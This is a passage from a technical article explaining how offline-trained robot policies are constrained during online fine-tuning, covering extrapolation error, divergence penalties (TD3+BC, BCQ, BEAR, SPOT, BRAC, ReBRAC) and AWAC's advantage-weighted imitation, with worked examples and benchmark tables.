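# Implicit and explicit constraints on policy divergence when offline-trained robot policies are fine-tuned online

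## Why a robot policy is held near its earlier behaviour

Offline-to-online fine-tuning trains robots in two stages. Engineers first train a controller on a fixed set of recorded attempts at a task. They then let the robot act, record what happens and continue training with the new data. Starting from recordings avoids much of the slow and risky trial and error of learning from scratch, but recordings are seldom enough on their own. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a grasping system that learned well from about 500,000 logged grasps and still improved considerably with further practice.

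During online fine-tuning, most methods limit how far the policy may move from its earlier behaviour. An explicit constraint measures this distance and penalizes it. An implicit constraint trains the policy to imitate stored actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value, without computing a distance. A designer can also build the limit into the policy's structure, so that training can only select, steer or slightly correct the outputs of a pretrained policy. All three approaches are used because a program that learns from recordings must estimate the value of unrecorded actions, and those estimates can be badly wrong.

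### A drawer, ten demonstrations and 500 imperfect attempts

In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) had a Sawyer robot arm use a hook to pull open a drawer. They used data from 10 demonstrations, which a person gave by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, and 500 attempts by a program that had learned to imitate those demonstrations.

The state s is the information available to the robot at a given moment, here four numbers for the positions of the arm's tip and the drawer. The action a is what the robot does next, here three numbers for the velocity of the tip. After each action the robot receives a reward r, which is 0 once the drawer is open past a threshold and −1 at every step before that. (The paper swaps these two values, evidently by mistake, since that would reward a closed drawer.) The goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where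 the discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the return is about −26 if the drawer opens after 30 steps, about −39.5 if it opens after 50, and −100 if it never opens.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state and is usually a neural network. The behaviour policy πβ is whatever produced the recordings, in this case a mixture of a person and an imitator. A second network, the critic Q(s,a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Subtracting the policy's average value in that state, V(s), gives the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is positive when an action is better than the policy's average. A replay buffer stores every transition (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state.

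Actor-critic methods alternate between two updates. In policy evaluation, the program draws a batch of transitions from the buffer, computes for each one the Bellman target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(·|s′),

and moves Q(s,a) towards y. In policy improvement, it adjusts the actor, which is the policy under training, so that its actions at the stored states have higher Q. The first stage need not use any of this: *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) starts from policies that came out of plain supervised imitation.

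Four of the five quantities in the Bellman target and its update come from the recorded data. The fifth, the next action a′, comes from the current policy, and perhaps nobody has ever tried it in the next state s′.

### How an untried action gets a high value

Suppose that in state s′ the hook sits just in front of the handle. All the recorded actions there are slow forward movements, with a true value of −30. A fast sideways sweep would miss the handle and jam the arm, so its true value is −100. The critic is a neural network, which outputs a value for any input, so it extrapolates from the slower movements and gives the sweep a value of, say, −10. (All these values are invented.) Offline training never tests this estimate, because the buffer contains no sideways sweeps. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation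 error and note that without similar data the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

Such errors can make an estimate too high or too low. If the critic had valued the sweep at −150, little harm would have followed, because the actor would have avoided it. But policy improvement searches for high values, so among the many unsupported actions (those with little or no recorded data near them), it finds the ones the critic happens to overestimate. The actor therefore now gives the sweep a high probability, and errors that were random across actions become a consistent overestimate for the actions the policy favours.

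Bootstrapping, the critic's use of its own estimates as training targets, then spreads the error to earlier steps. The recorded step that led to s′ was sensible, and its target should be −1 + 0.99 × (−30) = −30.7. With the sweep as a′, the target becomes −1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.9. The step before that gets about −11.8 instead of −31.4. Discounting shrinks the original error of 20 by only one per cent per step, so fifty steps back, at states where the data are plentiful, the estimate is still about 12 too high.

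Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into an inequality for Q-learning, where the target uses the highest-valued next action. Write δₖ for the critic's total error after k rounds of training and eₖ for the fresh error of the latest round. Then

δₖ(s,a) ≤ eₖ(s,a) + γ max over a′ of E[δₖ₋₁(s′,a′)].

The maximum is taken over all next actions, including actions that don't appear in the data, for which nothing reduces e. States are less of a concern during offline training because, as Levine and colleagues point out, the critic evaluates only states that appear in the data, so the action is the only input that can fall outside the data.

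Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper. Two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same growing buffer, but only one of them collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When they instead gave an agent a million transitions from an expert, it soon took actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. A larger dataset does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic method on expert recordings of a simulated runner and found that actual returns were negative while value estimates were positive and huge, whatever the number of samples.

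### What practice corrects, and at what price

Once the robot can act, new experience can correct the error. The arm sweeps sideways, the hook misses, and a transition with reward −1 and a jammed arm enters the buffer. Later updates lower the estimated value of the sweep, and then of the steps before it. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that overestimation can even help in ordinary online learning, because it leads the robot to collect data in regions it knows little about. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that standard algorithms fail on fixed data because they assume further interaction will correct mistakes.

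However, the critic can learn that the sweep is bad only after the arm has made it, and on a physical robot that may mean a bent hook. One attempt may not be enough, because the new transition is stored in a buffer with hundreds of old trajectories, and the critic still overrates other actions. Keeping the policy near its earlier behaviour limits how many of these errors the robot has to discover by acting on them. This is the reason for a limit in the online stage, even though none is necessary in principle.

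### The constrained problem and two ways to get it wrong

In its general form the actor's task is to

maximise E[Q(s,a)] over π, with s from the buffer and a from π(·|s), subject to D(π, π_ref) ≤ ε.

D is a measure of how much two policies differ. The reference policy π_ref is the policy the actor must stay close to, which may be the behaviour policy, a frozen pretrained policy, or a recent version of the actor itself. The divergence budget ε is the largest divergence allowed. Many methods replace this hard limit with a penalty and maximise E[Q(s,a)] − α D(π, π_ref), where a larger penalty weight α corresponds to a smaller ε. Levine and colleagues add that limiting how far actions diverge also bounds how far the robot drifts into unfamiliar states, but this bound grows with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and is very loose in practice.

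For learning from a fixed dataset, Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that sets the cost of a loose limit beside the cost of a tight one. Rearranged a little, it says that the average shortfall from the best possible policy is in the long run at most

γCe/(1−γ)² + L/(1−γ).

Here e is the fresh critic error that permitted policies can encounter, averaged over the data. C grows as those policies visit states further from the data, and equals 1 if the only permitted policy is the one that recorded the data. L is the value lost at a single step because the limit may exclude the best policy. Loosening the limit raises C and lowers L. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies Ce by 9,900 and L by 100, which may explain why methods for fixed data are so cautious. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't specify how to choose ε. But new data should reduce e, so by this reasoning the limit should loosen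 as fine-tuning continues.

If ε is too large, the actor can reach the overrated actions, and performance falls when fine-tuning begins. This drop is often temporary. Across 24 runs in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median recovery took 12,000 online steps. If ε is too small, the robot rarely tries anything new, so it keeps opening the drawer about as well as its imperfect teachers did and improves slowly. Nair and colleagues saw both problems in one algorithm, which improved slowly under its standard limit and got worse at first under a weaker one. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between stability (keeping what the policy learned in pretraining) and plasticity (adapting to new data).

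A drop in performance may also have causes other than a loose limit. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, trace sharp early drops to a critic that ranks actions differently from the policy it is supposed to improve.

### Measuring the distance: KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over actions,

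D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. It is zero when p and q are identical, and it changes when they swap places. Suppose the reference policy approaches the handle from the left half the time and from the right half the time, while the fine-tuned policy always comes from the left:

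D_KL(π‖π_ref) = 1 × log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats

D_KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 × log(0.5/1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0) = ∞

The upper line averages over what the new policy does. The penalty is small if the new policy drops the right-hand approach, but infinite if it puts any probability on an action the reference never takes. That is roughly what a guard against unsupported actions should do, and Nair and colleagues write their limit in this direction. The lower line averages over what the reference does, so the new policy cannot drop any action the reference takes.

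Textbooks call D_KL(π_ref‖π) the forward, or mode-covering, direction and D_KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse, or mode-seeking, direction, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Nair and colleagues call the same quantity "forward" in their main text and "reverse" in their appendix, so checking which distribution comes first is safer than relying on the label.

The direction of the divergence matters most when the policy's distribution is too simple to match its target. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) considers fitting one bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the forward divergence centres the curve between the peaks and stretches it over both. Minimising the reverse divergence leaves it on one peak, possibly the worse one. In the drawer task, the midpoint between a left and a right approach could drive the hook into the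 front of the handle.

### One peak or several

Most actor-critic methods use a Gaussian policy, which outputs a mean and a spread for each action coordinate and so has exactly one peak. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) illustrates the resulting problem with a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side. The policy averages left and right and heads for the middle.

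A flow policy avoids this by turning random noise into an action over several small steps. During training, the program picks a recorded action a, a noise vector z and a time t between 0 and 1, and trains a network to output the direction a − z at the point ta + (1−t)z. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the network's directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Different noise can lead to different peaks. A diffusion policy also starts from noise but removes it gradually, which takes 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, according to Nahim and colleagues. Computing a KL penalty requires log π(a|s). A Gaussian policy gives this value by a simple formula, but a flow policy requires either heavy computation through all the steps or an approximation.

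Researchers disagree about whether robots need the extra peaks, and most of the evidence comes from simulation, where three benchmarks are often used. D4RL supplies recorded datasets that range in quality from random to expert, and scales scores so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. OGBench includes maze, cube-moving and puzzle tasks, on which researchers commonly train for a million offline steps before going online. Robomimic provides human demonstrations of manipulation by simulated robot arms.

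Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared flow policies with networks that predict a single action, using the same architectures on 28 imitation benchmarks, including Robomimic and D4RL tasks. The flow policies led by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly those that demand high precision. Replacing a flow policy's samples with their average barely hurt performance, with success falling from 80% to 76% on a precise tool-hanging task. Pan and colleagues conclude that the ability to model several peaks in the action distribution does not explain the flow policies' advantage. One result leaves a little room for doubt, because the flow policy's lead shrank from 20 points to 8 when they replaced human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of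 Flow Policies*, still reach a similar view from large pretrained models. When they replaced the output layer of one such model with a Gaussian, success over 50 simulated household tasks fell only from 58.2% to 57.6%.

A more flexible policy can perform worse. On D4RL's narrow datasets for a simulated hand, *Value Flows* (2025) reports a 10% higher mean score with Gaussian imitation policies than with flow policies, and conjectures that the flow policies were sampling actions not supported by the data.

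Those comparisons involve little or no online practice, and fine-tuning may favour a different policy shape. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026), flow and Gaussian policies were trained with the same critic loss on ten simulated tasks. A million online steps raised the flow policy's average success from 57.1% to 73.1%, but the Gaussian's only from 61.5% to 62.9%. The Gaussian's small average gain hides large changes on individual tasks, including a rise from 34.7% to 94.7% on one maze and a fall from 97.3% to 33.3% on one puzzle. The results suggest that flow policies gain more from fine-tuning, but there were only three runs per task.

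## Penalising a measured distance from the data

An explicit constraint such as D(π, π_ref) ≤ ε limits the distance between the trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref. The natural reference for a dataset is the behaviour policy πβ, but the distance to it is hard to measure because the program has only samples from πβ, not a formula for it. In the drawer task the same state almost never occurs twice, so each state comes with one recorded action and no distribution. The program can either fit a model of πβ and measure the distance to that, or compare the policy's action directly with the recorded one.

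### Distance to the recorded action

TD3+BC skips the model. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, a standard actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single action π(s) in each state. They added a behaviour cloning (BC) term, which is the squared error of plain imitation. The actor maximises

E[w Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²], with s and a from the buffer.

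Dividing by w gives the penalised objective E[Q] − αD with α = 1/w. Only the critic has to be estimated. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

One coordinate of the action is enough to see what such a penalty does. Near the recorded action a_data, approximate the critic by a straight line with slope g. The actor then maximises wQ(a) − (a − a_data)², and setting the derivative wg − 2(a − a_data) to zero gives

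a = a_data + wg/2.

So the action moves away from the recorded one by half of w times the critic's slope. The penalty always produces a balance point, but a steeper critic puts that point further away, and the formula sets no limit on the distance. If the critic's error is δ(a), the error adds wδ′(a)/2 to the shift. A critic that overrates every action by the same 20 adds no shift, because the slope of its error is zero.

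In the earlier example of the hook in front of the handle, the recorded forward movement was worth −30, and the critic gave a sideways sweep −10 instead of its true −100. The sideways velocity a is 0 for the recorded movement and 1 for the sweep, which is the fastest the arm can go. If the critic's estimate rises evenly between them, its slope g is 20. With w = 1, the balance point would be at 10, beyond the arm's limit, so the actor goes all the way to the sweep. With w = 0.05, it stops at 0.5, halfway to a movement that jams the arm. The true slope is −70, so the critic is moving the actor in the wrong direction. A hard limit of 0.1 on the distance would have kept the actor within 0.1 whatever the slope.

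The same formula explains why TD3+BC rescales Q. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared term is at most 4 per coordinate, but the size of Q depends on the units of the reward. An engineer who charges −10 per step instead of −1 makes every slope ten times steeper, and the policy then moves ten times as far from the data, though the task is the same. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

w = 2.5 / (average of |Q| over the batch)

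and treat it as a constant when they compute gradients. Multiplying the rewards by ten now divides w by ten, and the shift stays the same. With an average |Q| of 50 in the drawer task, w is the 0.05 of the example, so the default setting would let the actor go halfway to the sweep.

Rescaling removes the effect of units but does little about a local error, because one steep region hardly changes an average over a batch. It also changes w when it should not. In a task with no fixed end, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100 at γ = 0.99 without changing any slope. If the values were around −20, they are now around 80, and w falls to a quarter of what it was.

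On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979, against 595 for plain behaviour cloning. The next best method, Fisher-BRC, reached 975, but it also had to train a generative model and took over two hours, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference. Performance fell on some tasks when the constant was 1, where imitation dominates, or 4, where the critic dominates.

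The squared term can work poorly when similar states have different recorded actions, because its average over the data equals the squared distance from π(s) to the mean recorded action, plus a constant. If half the recordings approach the handle from the left (a = −0.5) and half from the right (a = 0.5), the term is smallest at a = 0, which moves straight into the handle. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, minimising this term is the same as minimising the forward divergence D_KL(πβ‖π).

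### A model that proposes actions

An earlier method, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), fits a model of the data and lets it propose the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced BCQ together with their analysis of extrapolation error. Its model G is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress each recorded action into a short random code and to rebuild the action from it. Given a state and a fresh random code, the VAE produces a new action that resembles the recorded ones. The robot draws n candidates from G(s), a second network ξ corrects each of them by at most Φ per coordinate, and the critic picks the winner:

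π(s) = the corrected action aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ) with the highest Q, where aᵢ comes from G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ.

BCQ must therefore learn a generative model and a correction network as well as its two critics. The numbers n and Φ set how tight the constraint is. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy simply imitates the behaviour in the data. As n grows and Φ widens to the full range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning.

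BCQ has no distance term in the actor's objective, so it constrains the policy by construction. It belongs beside the explicit penalties because their designers were reacting to it, and because it handles a steep critic differently. In the one-dimensional example, the correction moves the action towards the sweep by Φ and no further. At the usual Φ of 0.05, that is a tenth of the shift under TD3+BC. This limit applies only to the correction, so if the VAE proposes an action with no data near it, the critic's values can still lead BCQ to select it.

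In all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy, even when 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. Kumar and colleagues, however, found BCQ too cautious. Its returns were often close to those of behaviour cloning on data from a half-trained policy, and it did poorly on random data.

### The same frequencies, or only the same actions

Kumar and colleagues attributed this to BCQ's attempt to match the data's distribution. Suppose that the robot hooks the handle properly in one recording out of ten and pushes at it in the other nine. A constraint that matches the distribution pulls the policy towards the same frequencies, so it should keep pushing most of the time. A constraint on the support only forbids actions that the behaviour policy takes rarely or never, so the policy may hook the handle every time. Formally, Kumar and colleagues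 require π(a|s) = 0 wherever πβ(a|s) is below a threshold, and do not restrict the other probabilities. For a policy that always hooks, D_KL(π‖πβ) is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, whereas a support constraint with a threshold below 10% imposes no penalty. The two constraints differ most when the data come from random actions, because staying close to their frequencies means acting at random, even though the data may cover every good action.

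The argument depends on where the critic is accurate. Kumar and colleagues expect a large network's error to be bounded wherever there is some data, and expect the exact amount of data to matter less. This is plausible, but they don't prove it, and the critic's estimate is presumably worse for an action that appears in one recording in ten thousand than for a common one.

Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), replaces the support condition with a distance that the program can compute from samples, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take a few actions x from the policy and a few actions y from the data. Then

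MMD² = average k(x,x′) − 2 × average k(x,y) + average k(y,y′),

where the kernel k scores how similar two actions are, high for neighbours and close to zero for distant ones. If the two sets of actions overlap well, the terms nearly cancel. If the policy's actions lie elsewhere, the middle term vanishes and the total is large. The formula needs no probability densities. The actor's problem is to

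maximise E[minⱼ Qⱼ(s,a)] subject to E[MMD(πβ, π)] ≤ ε,

with the minimum over several critics and ε = 0.05. BEAR enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight α that the program adjusts as it trains: α rises while the average MMD is above ε and falls while it is below.

MMD needs several data actions per state, but the recordings supply only one, so Kumar and colleagues fit a Gaussian model of πβ and sample from it. Nair and colleagues object that such a model is hard to keep accurate once online data arrive. MMD is also only loosely tied to support. With unlimited samples, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it constrains action frequencies as well as support. Kumar and colleagues therefore rely on a small-sample effect. In simulations with fewer than about ten samples, the MMD between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution over the same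 range was roughly the same as between the Gaussian and itself. Consistent with this, BEAR did somewhat better with 4 samples than with 10.

SPOT (Supported Policy OpTimization) writes the support condition down directly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the requirement that log πβ(π(s)|s) exceed a threshold in every state. That is far too many conditions to enforce, so they average over states and turn the average into a penalty. The actor maximises

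E[Q(s, π(s)) + α log πβ(π(s)|s)].

The quantity to estimate is now the density πβ(a|s). A pretrained VAE provides a lower bound on log πβ(a|s), and Wu, Wu and colleagues keep this VAE fixed during online fine-tuning.

The two approaches to the handle show how SPOT differs from TD3+BC. If the recorded actions have a spread of 0.1 around each of −0.5 and 0.5, their log density is about 0.7 at either peak and −11 at the midpoint. SPOT therefore penalises the midpoint heavily, and the critic's values determine the side. TD3+BC penalises the average squared distance, which is 0.26 at the midpoint and 0.51 at the peaks, so it favours the midpoint, the wrong action.

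SPOT's penalty is still not a pure support constraint, because log πβ keeps rising towards the most common action instead of levelling off above the threshold. If the data form a single bell curve with spread σ, the penalty is α/(2σ²) times the squared distance to the mean. A critic with slope g then shifts the action from the mean by gσ²/α, so a steep critic error still moves the policy. In this case SPOT behaves like TD3+BC with a weaker penalty where the recorded actions vary more.

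To compare methods at equal strictness, Wu, Wu and colleagues trained each with several settings and measured how improbable its least typical actions were under the data. At any given level of strictness, SPOT earned the highest returns among six methods, while BEAR met only a loose constraint and performed poorly. However, they measured improbability with SPOT's own density model, and only SPOT optimises that density directly. Replacing the VAE with a Gaussian was more informative. It lowered scores, especially on maze tasks and on datasets that mix two skill levels, where a single bell curve would fit worst.

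Papers disagree about which of these methods are explicit and which are implicit. Wu, Wu and colleagues class methods by whether they directly restrict the density of their actions under the data, which makes BCQ explicit and BEAR and TD3+BC implicit. Kumar and colleagues write that BCQ constrains the policy implicitly. Here, a method counts as explicit if it computes a distance and puts it into the actor's objective. BEAR, SPOT and TD3+BC are therefore all explicit, although TD3+BC fits no behaviour model.

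### Does the choice of distance matter?

In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) tested which components of these designs mattered. Their framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic), trains the actor to maximise E[Q(s,a)] − αD(π, πβ) for any distance D, and can apply the same penalty in the critic. They started with BEAR and changed one component at a time on four simulated robots. Each robot had five datasets of a million transitions, collected with a partially trained policy and different kinds of added noise. For every variant, they searched six learning rates and five constraint strengths.

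The Lagrange multiplier was the first component to be removed. At BEAR's recommended ε, the weight α kept rising throughout training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the limit and BEAR was in effect using a large penalty. A fixed α, tuned in the same way, performed modestly but consistently better.

They then compared four distances: MMD, ordinary KL, and "dual" forms of KL and the Wasserstein distance (the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). MMD and ordinary KL require a fitted model of πβ. The dual forms need no such model, but they train an extra network to separate the policy's actions from the recorded ones. The table gives pairs of average returns over the five datasets, the first with a penalty on the actor only and the second with a penalty on both actor and critic.

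| Distance | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 2,412 / 2,684 | 6,168 / 6,300 | 1,902 / 2,036 | 2,857 / 3,090 |
| KL, fitted model | 2,233 / 2,561 | 6,074 / 6,169 | 2,040 / 2,389 | 2,860 / 3,096 |
| KL, dual | 2,152 / 2,411 | 6,035 / 6,193 | 1,790 / 1,908 | 2,877 / 3,147 |
| Wasserstein, dual | 2,284 / 2,487 | 5,943 / 5,987 | 1,983 / 1,957 | 2,689 / 2,795 |
| *Half-trained policy* | *1,241* | *4,206* | *1,202* | *1,439* |

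All the variants clearly beat the half-trained policy, but no distance was best on every task. MMD did best on Ant and HalfCheetah, KL on Hopper, and dual KL, narrowly, on Walker2d. The dual forms were more sensitive to their settings, probably because training two networks against each other is delicate.

This contradicts Kumar and colleagues, who found KL worse than MMD on Hopper and Walker2d even after extensive tuning. Wu, Tucker and Nachum warn that KL looks worse if it is run with settings chosen for MMD. They compared the two on more datasets and also tuned the learning rate, so their result deserves more weight. They also briefly tried distances designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. They guess that this is because noise in the recordings mostly produces a variety of states, with little variety of actions in any one state. However, all their data came from one policy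 plus noise, so the distribution of actions rarely had two separate peaks, which is the case where support matching should help most.

A tuned penalty that works well on some data doesn't always work well on other data. In Fujimoto and Gu's comparison on D4RL, which took its BRAC scores from earlier publications, the actor-only version of BRAC scored 284 in total, less than half the score of plain cloning. On the three expert datasets it scored between −0.2 and 6.6, while cloning scored between 56 and 112. Fujimoto and Gu see no fundamental argument for preferring one distance to another, which is part of their case for using the squared distance, since it takes the least computation. Some later methods also use the squared distance, but measure it from the action of a frozen flow policy.

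### A second penalty, in the critic

When BRAC penalises the critic as well, the Bellman target becomes

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − αD(π(·|s′), πβ(·|s′))].

Later departures from the data then lower Q, just as lower rewards do. An actor-only penalty applies only to the current step. With the second penalty, the actor also avoids a well-supported action if it leads to states where the policy would have to leave the data. In the table, the second penalty raises the average return in 15 of 16 cases, usually by a little, but Wu, Tucker and Nachum found it slightly more sensitive to tuning. *BRAC+* (2021) describes the two versions as similar in performance and builds on the simpler one.

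Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined the second penalty with TD3+BC's squared distance and gave each penalty its own weight. In their method, ReBRAC, the actor maximises

E[Q(s, π(s)) − α₁(π(s) − a)²],

with Q rescaled as in TD3+BC, and the critic's target is

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α₂(a′ − a′_data)²],

where a′ is the policy's next action and a′_data the recorded one. ReBRAC needs no behaviour model, but each stored transition must include the action that came next. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches on some tasks, a higher discount factor in mazes, and layer normalisation in the critic, which keeps the signals inside the network at a constant scale.

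Tarasov and colleagues removed these pieces one at a time and averaged the scores over D4RL's locomotion, maze and hand tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| One shared weight for both penalties | 71.6 |
| No critic penalty | 71.5 |
| No layer normalisation | 38.0 |
| No actor penalty | 11.4 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 58.3 |

The actor penalty is essential, while the critic penalty and the separate weights each contribute less than a point. For online fine-tuning, Tarasov and colleagues switch off the critic penalty and gradually relax the actor penalty. Layer normalisation matters far more than the critic penalty or the separate weights. They cite evidence that it prevents extreme value estimates away from the data. The one-dimensional example suggests that this helps because a critic that cannot rise steeply there has a smaller g, so the same penalty holds the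 policy closer to the data.

These results also weaken the case for support matching. ReBRAC's squared distance does not account for support, yet ReBRAC averages 76.8 on the six maze tasks, compared with 59.9 for SPOT, and totals 796 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 773. The two teams tuned and evaluated their methods differently, so these gaps are approximate. TD3+BC, which uses the same kind of squared penalty as ReBRAC, scored zero on the two largest mazes even after tuning. The differences among explicit methods therefore seem to depend more on how well the critic behaves away from the data than on which distance the penalty measures.

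## Imitating recorded actions in proportion to their value

An explicit KL penalty usually needs a fitted model of πβ, but the buffer already contains samples from πβ. In AWAC (advantage weighted actor-critic), Nair and colleagues start from the same KL limit and rearrange the problem into weighted imitation that needs only those samples.

### From a KL limit to weighted imitation

In a given state s, the actor's problem is to

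maximise Σ π(a|s) A(s,a) subject to D_KL(π‖πβ) ≤ ε and Σ π(a|s) = 1,

where the sums run over actions and become integrals when actions are continuous. Using the advantage A instead of Q changes nothing, because the two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action. The Lagrangian adds a multiplier λ for the divergence limit and a multiplier ν for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1:

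L = Σ π A + λ(ε − Σ π log(π/πβ)) + ν(1 − Σ π).

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one action and setting the result to zero gives

A(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s)/πβ(a|s)) − λ − ν = 0.

(The paper's appendix prints the λ terms with the opposite signs, which would favour the worst actions, but its final formula is correct.) Solving for π gives

π\*(a|s) = πβ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ πβ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ).

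The best policy within the limit therefore multiplies each action's frequency in the data by exp(A/λ), where λ is the temperature. A large λ leaves the frequencies almost unchanged, and a small λ concentrates the policy on the actions with the highest advantage. In principle ε determines λ, but Nair and colleagues set λ directly, so ε never appears in the algorithm. The same π\* also maximises E[A] − λ D_KL(π‖πβ), so λ corresponds to the penalty weight α.

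So far π\* is only a formula, and it still contains the unknown πβ. The actor is a neural network πθ with parameters θ, and training has to bring it close to π\*. AWAC does this by minimising

D_KL(π\*‖πθ) = Σ π\* log π\* − Σ π\* log πθ,

averaged over states in the buffer. The first sum does not depend on θ, so only the second matters. Inserting the formula for π\* turns it into

Σ πβ(a|s) × [exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)] × log πθ(a|s).

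At this step the behaviour model disappears. The only remaining role of πβ is to supply the probabilities in an average, and a program can estimate such an average from actions that πβ produced, without knowing how probable each of them was. The buffer is full of such actions. If the program also leaves out Z(s), the actor update is to

maximise E[exp(A(s,a)/λ) log πθ(a|s)] over θ, with s and a from the buffer.

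If every weight were 1, this would be plain behaviour cloning.

The direction of the divergence in this last step is essential. The opposite choice, D_KL(πθ‖π\*), equals

E[log πθ(a|s) − log πβ(a|s) − A(s,a)/λ] + log Z(s), with a from πθ.

The average is now over the actor's own actions, so computing it requires log πβ for actions that may not be in the buffer, and the critic must estimate their values too. Multiplying this average by λ gives the explicit KL penalty again. Both methods therefore have the same optimum, π\*, and their results differ only when the network cannot represent π\* exactly.

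Leaving out Z(s) doesn't change the preferences among actions within a state, because Z(s) scales all their weights equally, but it gives states where the recorded actions differ widely in value more influence on the network. When Nair and colleagues estimated Z(s) from ten sampled actions instead of leaving it out, final success on three simulated hand tasks fell from 98% to 84%, from 95% to 0% and from 54% to 0%. They suspect that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction.

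In states where all actions are equally good, every weight is the same and the actor copies the data. Prudencio and colleagues object to policy constraints in general because staying close to the data in such states has no benefit and can distort the network's behavior in other states.

### Three recorded actions and one that nobody tried

Suppose the recordings contain three actions in some state, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and advantages −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. At λ = 1, the weights exp(A/λ) are 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.364, 0.495 and 0.448, which sum to Z = 1.307. Dividing each product by Z gives the policy in the third row below.

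| Temperature λ | Policy π\* | Expected advantage | D_KL(π\*‖πβ), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Close to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Each further gain in expected advantage requires more divergence. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises the expected advantage by 0.30 and the divergence by 0.23 nats, while lowering it from 0.5 towards zero raises them by 0.41 and 1.24 nats. The temperature λ is the rate at which expected advantage increases with divergence, so at λ = 1 a small increase in divergence raises the expected advantage by about the same amount.

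Suppose a fourth action appears nowhere in the data, and the critic wrongly gives it an advantage of 10. At λ = 0.5 its weight would be e²⁰, or about 485 million, but its probability under πβ is zero, so the product is also zero. In practice the program never computes the weight, because no batch contains the action. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Critic Regularized Regression* that a policy of this kind stays within the support of the data if it is a table with a separate entry for every state and action.

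Unlike such a table, a neural network can give probability to actions that were never recorded. Suppose the three recorded actions are sideways velocities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the untried one is 0.5. A Gaussian policy fitted to the weighted data at λ = 0.5 has a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so it gives the untried velocity a higher density than any of the recorded ones. Even an accurate low estimate from the critic would not reduce that density, because the actor update never evaluates the untried action. Weighted imitation therefore stops the actor from searching for overrated actions, but it can still produce unsupported ones when the shape of the policy's distribution doesn't fit the data. A flow policy should be less prone to this.

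### The training loop

AWAC uses the same updates before and after the robot goes online:

1. Put the recorded dataset into the buffer.
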